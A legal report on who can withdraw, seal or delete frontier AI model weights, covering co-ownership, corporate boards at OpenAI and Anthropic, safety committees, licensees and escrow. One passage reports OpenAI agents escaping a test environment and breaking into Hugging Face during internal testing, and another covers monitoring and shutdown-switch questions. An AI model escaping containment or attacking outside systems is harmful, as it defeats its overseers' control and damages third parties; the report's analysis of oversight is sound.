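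Co-owners who cannot get along can usually ask a court for partition, which means dividing the property, or selling it and dividing the money. California's partition statute expressly covers personal property as well as land. Dividing the weights would not help A, because each lab already has a complete copy and a judge might regard that as a fair split.

A sale could help A if the court ordered both labs to hand over or erase their copies, leaving the buyer with the only one. A could then buy the model and delete it, but anyone could bid, and most bidders would want to run it. A would have an advantage over B because it would get back 60% of the sale price. A winning bid of $1 billion would therefore cost A $400 million, while the same bid would cost B $600 million. No court appears to have ordered such a sale of model weights. A bankruptcy court has separate powers to sell a co-owner's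 share.

In England, a 1925 statute lets co-owners with at least a half share in "chattels" ask a court to divide the property. Only A's share is large enough to apply, but a file may well not be a chattel.

### Whether owners have a right to destroy

Even a sole owner is not always free to destroy their property. In *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust* (1975), a Missouri woman's will directed her executor to tear down her house and sell the land. Her neighbours sued, and the court stopped the demolition as a waste that would harm them and benefit nobody.

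The legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz thinks courts have become too hostile to owners who want to destroy their property. In *The Right to Destroy* (2005), he gives a qualified defence of that right, covering buildings, patents, private papers, frozen embryos and works of art. People may write more candidly, and artists may experiment more freely, if they know they can destroy what they don't want seen. Destruction can also express something the owner cares about. He is more confident about living owners than about instructions in a will, because a living owner gives up the property's sale value and so has a reason to think carefully.

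Others put more weight on what the public loses when property is destroyed. In *Playing Darts with a Rembrandt* (1999), Joseph Sax argues that owning a great artwork or an important scientific archive should not include the right to ruin it. In *Of Buildings, Statues, Art, and Sperm* (2018), Gregory Alexander argues that owners have a duty to preserve some property because of what they owe to the communities they depend on.

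A lab that knows it can delete a model's weights may be more willing to train a risky model for research, much as the writer in Strahilevitz's example is more willing to keep a diary if she can destroy it later. A critic of deletion can answer that a frontier model's weights are a scientific record that nobody can exactly recreate.

Strahilevitz's point about cost works against A, though. A sole owner who burns a painting bears the whole loss, but if A deleted every copy of the model, it would bear 60% of the loss in value and B would bear the other 40%. A therefore has less reason to be careful than a sole owner, which weakens the case for trusting its judgment.

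The Missouri neighbours wanted the house kept because destroying it would harm them, whereas A wants to destroy the model because keeping it might harm other people. Neither Strahilevitz's argument nor his critics' was developed for property that is dangerous to keep.

### When the model endangers other people

American law sometimes excuses a person who destroys someone else's property to prevent a public disaster. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), a San Francisco official blew up a house to keep a fire from spreading, and California's Supreme Court held that he owed the owner nothing. The defence also covers personal property, and it applies if the person reasonably believed the destruction was necessary.

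A would struggle to use this defence. It suits an immediate danger, such as a fire in the next street, better than a capability that someone might misuse next year. B would also argue that deletion was unnecessary because sealing the weights could avert the danger. A would answer that a sealed file can be stolen, but a judge would want evidence of how likely that was. Even if the defence succeeded, it would only protect A from paying damages afterwards. It would not require B to delete anything, and A could not safely rely on it to excuse breaking into B's computers.

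The danger a model poses matters more when a court is choosing a remedy. Before American judges grant a permanent injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, they ask whether money would be enough, which side would suffer more and where the public interest lies. If B had promised not to run the model without approval, evidence that the model could help people build biological weapons would make an injunction much more likely. Without such a promise, A first has to find a legal right that B is violating, because the public interest alone does not give A one.

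A might do better suing as a member of the public than as a co-owner. It could argue that running the model is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with public safety. To bring that claim, private parties normally have to show a special injury of their own, so governments are better placed to do it.

A's warning could still influence B. Once A has told B in writing what the model can do, B cannot easily claim later that the harm was unforeseeable, and people injured by the model could use the letter as evidence in a negligence suit. The risk of such a suit might concern B's insurers and directors more than A's 60% stake does.

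### How each rule would decide the dispute

The table assumes that the labs have no contract on the subject and that the right in question covers the weights or the method of running them. The last row treats the weights like a shared physical object.

| Rule | Can A stop its own copy? | Can A stop B's copy? | Can A have every copy deleted? | Can B make A keep running the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
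| US patent | Yes | No | No | No |
| US copyright | Yes | No, but A may get a share of profits | No | No |
| English patent | Yes | No, but A can refuse to license C | No | No, though the comptroller might license C |
| English copyright | Yes | Yes, by refusing consent | No, since refusal only bars use | No |
| Trade secret | Yes | Probably not, unless B owes a duty of confidence | No | No |
| Shared goods, by analogy | Yes, while B has a copy | Probably not | Only by buying B out, perhaps at a partition sale | Very unlikely |

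A can shut down its own copy under every rule, but whether it can stop B's depends on the rule. Under the American rules, either owner can run the model alone, so B can continue even if A objects. English copyright law requires both owners to agree, so A can stop B by refusing consent. The policy behind this difference, as Lazerow describes it, is that the US approach spreads works more widely but leaves each owner with less control over its property.

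None of the rules lets one co-owner delete the other's copy. Even if a co-owner uses the English veto, the file stays on B's servers, where it can be stolen.

### Contracts that replace the defaults

Co-owners can override all the patent and copyright rules by agreement, so the labs' lawyers can reverse almost any answer in the table, but the agreement must be specific. Schering and Roussel had a written co-ownership agreement, and a clause quoted by the court required each company to tell the other about any infringement it discovered. They could sue together and split the costs and proceeds, or one could sue alone and keep whatever it won, with "reasonable assistance" from the other at its expense. Schering argued that a partner who has promised to assist a lawsuit cannot license the defendant. The court read the clause as covering help such as documents and witnesses. Since the clause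 did not mention licences, Roussel kept its default right to grant them.

A contract between A and B therefore needs to list the acts that require both labs' consent. A can shut the model down by refusing consent if both labs must agree to run it, but B can keep it running if both must agree to shut it down. The contract can, for instance, let either lab order a seal but require both to agree to deletion. B would accept those terms in the running example, but A would not get the outcome it wants.

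Some agreements require notice instead of consent. The European Union's standard grant agreement for its Horizon 2020 research programme let a joint owner grant outsiders non-exclusive licences to the results if it gave the other owners 45 days' notice and fair compensation, unless they had agreed otherwise. Under such terms, an owner who wanted the model shut down would have 45 days to persuade a co-owner not to license it, and would be compensated if the licence went ahead.

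A consent clause might not bind people outside the contract. In the Ninth Circuit's *Meredith v. Smith* (1944), the two owners of a book called *1000 Police Questions* had allegedly agreed that neither would license it without the other. One of them let a third man print it. According to Lazerow, the court found that the agreement had expired, but suggested that a licensee who knows of such an agreement gets no rights from a licence that breaches it. A licensee who does not know of it keeps its rights, and the owner who was bypassed can sue only the co-owner who granted the licence. A should make sure that C has read the consent clause before B offers C anything.

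If each lab has a veto, the two can deadlock, and contracts usually handle deadlock in stages. The dispute goes first to the two chief executives, and then perhaps to a mediator or an independent expert. An expert can determine whether a model passes a particular safety test, but is less suited to deciding how much risk the owners should accept. The contract also has to specify what happens to the model in the meantime, because A's veto is little use in an emergency if B can run the model during six months of talks.

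The final stage is often a buy-out. In a common version, called a Russian roulette clause, one owner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. If A valued the whole model at $500 million, B could take $200 million for its 40% or pay $300 million for A's 60%. The clause encourages A to name a fair price, because A does not know whether it will be buying or selling.

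This is a bad arrangement for a dangerous model because B can choose to buy, and A will then have sold its veto to the company it wanted to stop. A would be safer with an option to buy B's share after an agreed safety finding, provided B had no right to buy A's. The contract would also have to require B to erase its copies when it sells, and specify whether the price reflects what the model could earn or what it is worth once nobody may run it.

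Lazerow mentions another solution, which Abraham Bell and Gideon Parchomovsky proposed for copyright. The owners would put the copyright in trust, under one manager with a duty to all of them. No owner could then act without the others, as the US default allows, or block the rest, as a universal veto would allow. But Lazerow observes that the owners would lose control unless the manager was one of them. A manager who must serve the owners' interests would also need express permission to delete their most valuable asset for the benefit of outsiders.

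A will want an injunction to enforce the contract, because damages are little use once a dangerous model has escaped. Courts are reluctant to order a company to carry on a business. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket stay open although its lease required it to. That reluctance does not extend to promises not to do something, so a promise not to run the model without A's consent is much easier to enforce than a promise to keep it available. Many contracts state that a breach would cause irreparable harm, which helps in court but does not bind the judge.

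An injunction also takes time, while B can copy the file in hours. American courts can issue a temporary restraining order within days, and in urgent cases before the other side can respond. A would have to explain why it could not warn B first, and the obvious reason is that B might make another copy.

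## Directors, shareholders and safety committees when a company owns the weights

Labs A and B could avoid most of the rules on co-ownership by transferring the weights to a company and holding shares in it. Each lab might keep its copy of the file, but only on the company's terms, so the company could order both labs to delete their copies, a power neither lab has as a co-owner.

### What the board decides

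Delaware law governs OpenAI and Anthropic, as it does most large American companies. Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law puts a company's board in charge of its business, unless its charter provides otherwise. The board can therefore withdraw, seal or delete a model, or leave the choice to the chief executive. Even a shareholder with 60% of the shares cannot give the engineers orders.

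Holders of a majority of the votes can replace the directors without giving a reason, unless the charter staggers the directors' terms or otherwise protects them. They can usually do this by signing a document instead of calling a meeting, so a new board could vote on a shutdown the same day. In England, removing a director requires a meeting and 28 days' notice, although holders of 75% of the votes can usually instruct the board directly.

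Shareholders who dislike a decision can sue the directors on the company's behalf. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges do not second-guess directors who had no personal stake in a decision, informed themselves properly and honestly believed they were serving the company. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors lost that protection because they had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement. A board that deleted its main model after an equally brief discussion would invite the same criticism. Most charters now protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but a judge can still block a deletion.

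Even a careful board needs a reason tied to the company's interests. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founders of Craigslist, a classified-advertising website, wanted to protect its community-service culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The court held that the directors of an ordinary for-profit company cannot adopt a policy that openly gives up on increasing the company's value for shareholders. Directors who deleted a model purely to protect the public would be at risk under that ruling. But they could usually give a business reason too, because lawsuits could bankrupt a company whose model had helped someone build a biological weapon.

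Directors also risk being sued if they ignore the danger. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. If engineers tell a board that the company's only product is dangerous, the board has to take the report seriously, but the ruling does not require a particular response. Sealing the model would be easier to defend than deleting it, since the company would keep its asset.

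### Whether shareholders must vote on a deletion

Under section 271, a board needs the approval of a majority of the outstanding shares to "sell, lease or exchange" all or substantially all of the company's assets. In *Gimbel v. Signal* (1974), the court asked whether the assets were vital to the business and whether the deal would substantially affect the company's existence and purpose. It let Signal sell, without a shareholder vote, an oil business that made up about a quarter of its assets. A company that owned one frontier model and little else would need a vote to sell the weights, but a developer with several current models could probably sell the weights of one without a vote.

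Section 271 covers sales, leases and exchanges, so it does not seem to apply to deletion, even if the company would have nothing else of value left. A shareholder could argue that deletion should also need a vote, because it ends the business more completely than a sale does and Delaware requires a vote to dissolve a company. But the company would still exist after the deletion, with its staff, cash and know-how. Delaware courts also generally treat each section of the statute as independent, so a board may reach a result without a vote even if reaching it under another section would require one.

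Shareholders would vote on a sale of the weights but not on their deletion, which brings in no money. No Delaware court appears to have ruled on this question for model weights. The company's charter can give investors a veto over deletion.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. Section 365 requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose. Their directors can therefore shut down a model because it endangers strangers, without needing a business reason.

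Directors can also decide to keep the model running. They satisfy the balancing duty if they are informed and disinterested, and if at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve their decision. A board could cite the hospitals that depend on a model to keep it running, or the people it might harm to shut it down, and a court would probably accept either decision.

The people at risk cannot sue to enforce the balancing duty. Section 367 reserves that right for shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic completed its initial public offering on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, investors with about 24,100 shares between them could sue.

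### The conditions on OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, a public benefit corporation has run the business, and the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls that corporation and holds a 26% stake in it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to the change, in return for commitments. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

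Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security issues, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, not the shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual duty to balance the two. A director who voted to keep a dangerous model running for its revenue would break this rule.

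According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove directors, though shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Those shareholders could use this power against directors they consider too cautious. If the nonprofit opposed the removal and its 26% stake carries 26% of the votes, they would need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes.

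A board with the legal power to act may still be unable to make its decision last. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned within four days, while most of the directors responsible left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. Still, directors who withdrew OpenAI's main product could expect similar resistance.

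The nonprofit also has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment". The corporation had to agree to a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve the corporation's safety and security actions. The committee can also order steps to reduce a model's risks, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not a director of the corporation but may attend all of its board meetings.

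The committee has used these powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Requests for more information also delayed other models, and Kolter reported no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). But delaying a launch is much easier than withdrawing a released model, because no customer relies on the unreleased model yet.

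### Whether "release" covers a model already in use

It is unclear whether the committee could order OpenAI to withdraw a model that the public already uses. The "release" of a model ordinarily means its launch, which happens only once. The memorandum supports this narrow reading when it says the risk thresholds "would otherwise permit release", since a company seeks permission before a launch.

But the committee can require "mitigation measures" in general, up to halting a release. For a model in use, it could presumably require milder measures, such as blocking certain requests. Its oversight also covers "deployment", which normally includes the whole time a model is available. A court could reasonably conclude that a company which keeps offering a dangerous model is still releasing it.

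The approval right is less useful for withdrawing a model than for stopping a launch. The committee can block a launch by refusing to approve it, but the corporation may be able to keep an existing model running without doing anything that needs approval.

The committee has a weak claim to order deletion, because the phrase "up to and including" makes halting a release the upper limit of its power. It might be able to block managers from deleting weights on safety grounds, because that would be a safety action that needed its approval. The nonprofit's separate veto over sales of material assets would not apply, because deletion is not a sale.

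The nonprofit can also require the corporation to provide, free of charge, the access to models, staff and other resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what that means, the nonprofit's board has the final word. This power is limited, since it does not oblige the corporation to keep serving the public.

These powers apply to OpenAI and the companies it controls, but they would not by themselves stop Microsoft from using models under its own licence.

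### How well OpenAI's arrangement is working

Not For Private Gain, a campaign that includes members of the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, assessed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, relying on Kolter's testimony, but "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues.

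The main reason for that rating was an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed the tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems.

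The agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so a power limited to halting releases would not have prevented the attack. The committee would have needed to know what was happening in time and use its authority over development. Its members are part-time, and the critics found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. OpenAI has not published the contract containing the approval right or the 2024 document setting out the committee's powers.

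The critics opposed the restructuring, and they infer their doubts about the mission-only rule from the incident, without evidence of what any director considered. They also credit OpenAI with slowing its training and promising new safeguards in August. OpenAI has given the committee oversight of its investigation into the incident. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board, and the critics found that it had not yet named one. OpenAI has since addressed that complaint. In September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and became a non-voting observer on the corporation's board, Stokel-Walker reports.

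Only California and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, so a member of the public cannot sue to enforce it. The two parties can also agree to end it. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change their agreement if its structure hinders a stock market listing.

Kolter's testimony about delays came in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and early donors. Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit's work into a business. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, ruling for OpenAI. The ruling did not settle whether the restructuring broke a trust, or how far a donor can go in enforcing a charity's purpose. For now, the attorneys general are the outsiders best placed to hold OpenAI's nonprofit to its mission.

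### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) both describe the arrangement. The company has five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
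| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | One vote per share, but at most 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors |
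| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot order the company to withdraw a model. Anthropic states in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Shortly before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) described the trust as able to stop company decisions. To force a withdrawal, the trust would have to choose directors willing to order one. In its original design, the trust also received advance notice of certain major board actions, which would give it time to object (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

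The trust holds four of the board's seven seats, but its choice for one of them, the "designated" director, can be contested. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, states that if the trust chooses this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and put the decision to an employee vote. The trust would then have three undisputed seats, the same number as the founders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

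Vacancies can have a similar effect. In October 2026 one of the trust's four seats was empty, which left three directors on each side. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter in force that month let the chief executive break a tie. A trust that wants to stop a model against the chief executive's wishes therefore needs to keep all its seats filled.

The founders could lose their power. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

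Before the offering, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, according to a June report in Fortune. loops found no such power in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust's agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. It also warns them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says it must balance their financial interests against the public's. These warnings would make it hard for an investor to claim surprise if the board withheld or withdrew a profitable model on safety grounds.

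The filing is less clear to investors about who would make that decision. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that the release of a dangerous model be referred to the board. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, the company will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to speed up its own AI research. A board that withdrew the company's best model would depart from the plan that investors backed.

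### If A and B owned the company 60:40

Suppose A and B had put their weights into an ordinary Delaware company, with A holding 60% of the shares and B 40%. Without special terms, A could elect every director. The board could then withdraw the model and order both labs to delete their copies. If B refused, the company could seek an injunction as the owner of the weights. If A and B had co-owned the weights directly, A would have had to show that B had promised not to run the model.

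The directors would owe their duties to the company, even if A had chosen them and paid their salaries. They could not delete the weights just because A wanted it. To delete them, they would need evidence of the danger and a record showing that they had considered sealing the weights instead. If the labs had set the company up as a public benefit corporation, the directors could also rely openly on the danger to the public.

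B could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, to stop the deletion. B's case would be much stronger if A sold a competing model, because A would then gain from the deletion in a way that B would not. The directors could lose the protection of the business judgment rule and have to prove that they had treated B fairly. Since 2025, directors have been able to largely avoid this by having a committee of disinterested directors approve the decision, but A's employees could not credibly serve on it.

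While the case was pending, the judge would probably let the board seal the weights but not delete them, because the seal could be undone if B later won. A could therefore get the model out of use within days, but deletion might take months or never happen. B could not force the company to keep selling access in the meantime.

The deletion would also affect other parties' rights. If lender L had taken A's shares as collateral, L would be left with shares in a company that had lost its main asset. Licensee C could claim damages from the company if the shutdown broke C's contract.

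B could prevent all this by negotiating a veto over deletion before investing. In 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down a contract that gave one shareholder a long list of vetoes over a board's decisions, but the legislature soon amended the statute to allow such contracts.

In England, B could complain that A had run the company in a way that unfairly prejudiced B's interests. Judges who accept such a complaint usually order the majority to buy the minority's shares at a fair price. A might delete the model but then have to pay B 40% of what it had been worth.

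### If they owned it 50:50

If the labs held equal shares, each would normally appoint half the directors, and A's proposal to shut down the model would fail on a tied vote. A deadlock favours the side that wants no change. If the model were already on sale, the managers could keep selling access until they needed the board's approval for something such as a new computing contract. If the company had not yet launched the model and needed the board's approval to do so, A could block the launch by voting no.

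The Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian under section 226 when a divided board threatens the business with irreparable injury and the shareholders cannot break the deadlock. In *Shawe v. Elting* (2017), Delaware's Supreme Court upheld an order for a custodian to sell TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two founders could no longer work together. One founder then bought the other's stake.

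A custodian is unlikely to give A what it wants. The statute requires custodians to continue the business rather than liquidate it, unless the court orders otherwise. The statute also addresses injury to the business, so A would have to present the danger to the public as a danger to the company. A custodian might agree to withdraw the model while experts tested it, but would almost certainly want the court's approval before deleting it.

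Section 273 also lets either shareholder in a joint venture ask the court to end the venture and dispose of its assets, if there are only two shareholders, each owns half, and they have not agreed otherwise. A would not have to prove that B had done anything wrong. But unless B agreed to a plan that included deletion, the weights would probably go up for sale, and B could bid for them.

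## Licensees and escrow agents who hold their own copy

Labs A and B can agree to shut the model down, or the board of a company that owns it can order them to, but licensee C took no part in that decision and has paid to run the model until 2032. If C has its own copy, the model will keep running on C's machines even if the labs delete their copies.

### Why the owner's decision does not bind a licensee

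A licence is the owner's promise not to sue someone for a use that the owner could otherwise prevent. An owner who grants one for free, with no end date, can usually revoke it, but American courts treat paid licences differently. In *Asset Marketing Systems v. Gagnon* (2008), a contractor had written six programs for a marketing company and told it to stop using them once their relationship ended. The Ninth Circuit held that the company could keep using the programs because it had paid for them, which made its licence irrevocable even though it was unwritten. C has a written licence with an end date, so A can end it early only if the contract allows this or C seriously breaches the contract.

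C does not breach its contract just because A discovers that the model is dangerous. A could instead try two doctrines of contract law. The first excuses a party whose performance has become impracticable because of an event that neither side expected. It might free A from sending C updates, but it would not require C to stop anything. The second lets judges refuse to enforce a contract that would seriously harm the public. It works well against a party who needs a court to enforce the contract, but C already has the file, and A is the one asking for an order.

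A may not be the right party to request a shutdown. If both labs signed C's licence, A probably cannot use its termination clause without B unless the contract allows it. If B granted the licence alone, as the American default rules for co-owners permit, A has no contract with C.

If C instead reaches the model through A's servers, A can refuse C's requests and leave C to claim damages. Terms for hosted software commonly let the provider suspend a customer for security or legal reasons, and the provider can do so within minutes. In a licence for C's own copy, the same clause only lets A demand that C stop, and A has to go to court if C refuses. The clause should specify whether C must stop running the model, seal the weights or delete them, because a judge would probably read "suspend" as only requiring C to stop running it.

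A could try to keep physical control by giving C software that contacts A's servers before it loads the weights. This works only while C uses A's software. Using it to shut down C's copy without clear permission in the contract is also risky. In 1990, during a payment dispute, the software supplier Logisticon remotely disabled the programs that ran the cosmetics company Revlon's distribution centres, stopping work there for about three days. Revlon sued, and the companies settled. Under today's computer-crime statutes, A could face a claim for doing the same to C.

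Customers doing sensitive work may refuse a shutdown switch. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) concerns one such customer, the US Department of War, which used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, mainly on the theory that the company kept backdoor access to the deployed model. The court found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access" and held the label unlawful. Anthropic could not see directly how the department used Claude Gov. A monitoring tool recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not read them and the tool could not intervene. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare were therefore purely contractual.

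If Anthropic had kept an off switch, the department would have had a better argument for calling the company a risk. A and C would have the same disagreement, because a switch that lets A stop a dangerous model also lets A disable C's business.

### Microsoft's licence from OpenAI

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models, the best-known of this kind, also runs to 2032. Microsoft sells access to the models through Azure, its cloud business, so it runs copies on its own machines.

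*Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the UK Competition and Markets Authority's decision on whether Microsoft had taken control of OpenAI, describes the companies' earlier terms. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, though OpenAI could use it too. OpenAI kept some of its property entirely for itself, including anything relating to AGI. OpenAI had to host all its models on Microsoft's Azure. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, it told Microsoft less than an hour before the public announcement. Days later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability" to continue.

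The AGI exception let OpenAI withhold a future model from Microsoft but gave it no obvious way to recall an earlier one. The two companies narrowed the exception in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and would now cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". An independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

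Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. This category included models meant only for internal use. Microsoft kept its rights to the weights of other models, and the code for running them, through 2032. If OpenAI's safety committee stopped a launch, OpenAI might argue that the unreleased model was now an internal one, so Microsoft's rights to it would end sooner. Microsoft could answer that OpenAI had built it as a product. The announcement does not settle the question.

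OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but that the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, interprets this as removing the clause that would have stopped payments once OpenAI reached AGI. Losing exclusivity does not weaken Microsoft's right to run the models it has. It may make a complete shutdown harder, because OpenAI can now serve all its products through any cloud provider, and each provider that hosts a model may hold another copy of the weights.

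The contract is secret. In its published decision, the regulator blacked out a rule on any use of OpenAI's intellectual property, what OpenAI must disclose to Microsoft, and the end of a sentence about what neither company may do with OpenAI's models. Neither the visible text nor the two announcements mention a right for OpenAI to suspend Microsoft's use on safety grounds, though the contract may contain one. The nearest public wording is the phrase about "appropriate safety guardrails", which most naturally applies only to models built after AGI. It could mean that Microsoft must run those models with safeguards, or that OpenAI may withhold them until the safeguards exist. The 2026 announcement does not repeat the phrase.

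In ordinary retirements, OpenAI and Microsoft can stop serving the same model at different times. OpenAI's developer documentation defines "shutdown" as the point when a model stops accepting requests through the company's standard interface, which this report calls withdrawal. OpenAI set the shutdown of its image model gpt-image-1-mini for 1 December 2026, while Microsoft's schedule, as of June 2026, kept the model available until 7 April 2027. *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives 11 December 2026 as OpenAI's shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while Microsoft's date was 6 February 2027.

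These gaps give customers time to move, and the companies may well have agreed on them. They do not show that Microsoft would refuse an urgent request to stop. According to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a guide for developers, OpenAI can shorten its notice periods if safety or compliance requires it. But that policy governs OpenAI's own service, so after an urgent withdrawal the copies on Azure would keep running until Microsoft acted too. Microsoft would have strong reasons to cooperate, because it held about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 reorganisation and would not want to be the company still selling a model that its developer had called dangerous.

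### Weights that anyone can download

An owner has the least control after publishing the weights. In a 2024 report, the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, concluded that developers who do this "cannot rescind access to the weights". The developers also can no longer see how people use the weights.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and removed it about a day later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the weights posted them elsewhere. They also had a legal defence against any demand to stop, because the researchers had released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that describes its permissions as perpetual and irrevocable.

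Other open-weight licences give the developer more rights on paper. Meta's licence for its Llama models lets Meta terminate it if a user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the files. Meta has no general right to end the licence of a user who has obeyed the terms only because it has discovered a danger. The licence for the first versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion went further and reserved a right to restrict prohibited uses "remotely or otherwise". However, the developer can't remotely disable a downloaded weights file, so it would still have to find each user and sue.

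A cloud provider that retires an open-weight model only closes its own service. Microsoft scheduled DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, for retirement on 13 August 2026, but anyone with the file could still run it after that. Because publication is permanent, a partner may want a say in the decision to publish. The October 2025 terms allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models only if they met "requisite capability criteria", which the companies did not publish. A and B could write a similar limit into their contract and list the tests a model must pass before either lab publishes it.

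### How software escrow works

A licensee without a copy of the weights can arrange through escrow to receive one if its supplier fails. Software escrow developed to protect customers who could run a program but did not have the source code needed to repair it. The usual contract has three parties: the depositor, who owns or supplies the software; the beneficiary, who depends on it; and the escrow agent. Because the beneficiary signs the contract, it has rights directly against the agent and need not rely on the supplier to request the release.

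The depositor then hands over the material and keeps it up to date. Codekeeper's *AI escrow*, a sales page from one escrow company, describes copying each part of an AI system daily into encrypted storage that nobody can edit afterwards. Prices start at $599 a month for one AI application, plus a $499 setup fee. The locked copies protect C, because A cannot quietly replace good weights with useless ones. But A could later be unable to have a file erased if the agent's system keeps it for a fixed period. Before depositing anything, A should check for such a period and ask whether the agent keeps older versions.

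To verify a deposit, Codekeeper checks each month that the agreed parts are there, but a complete set of files may still not run. Its more expensive plan, at $1,019 a month, includes up to four test rebuilds a year on supported technology. These tests mean one more organisation runs the weights, so if the model is dangerous, A would want a say in how the agent secures its test machines.

The agent releases the deposit when an event named in the contract occurs. Codekeeper's examples are insolvency, discontinued support and a serious breach by the supplier, though the parties can choose their own. Insolvency raises separate problems because bankruptcy law restricts some clauses that take effect when a company files.

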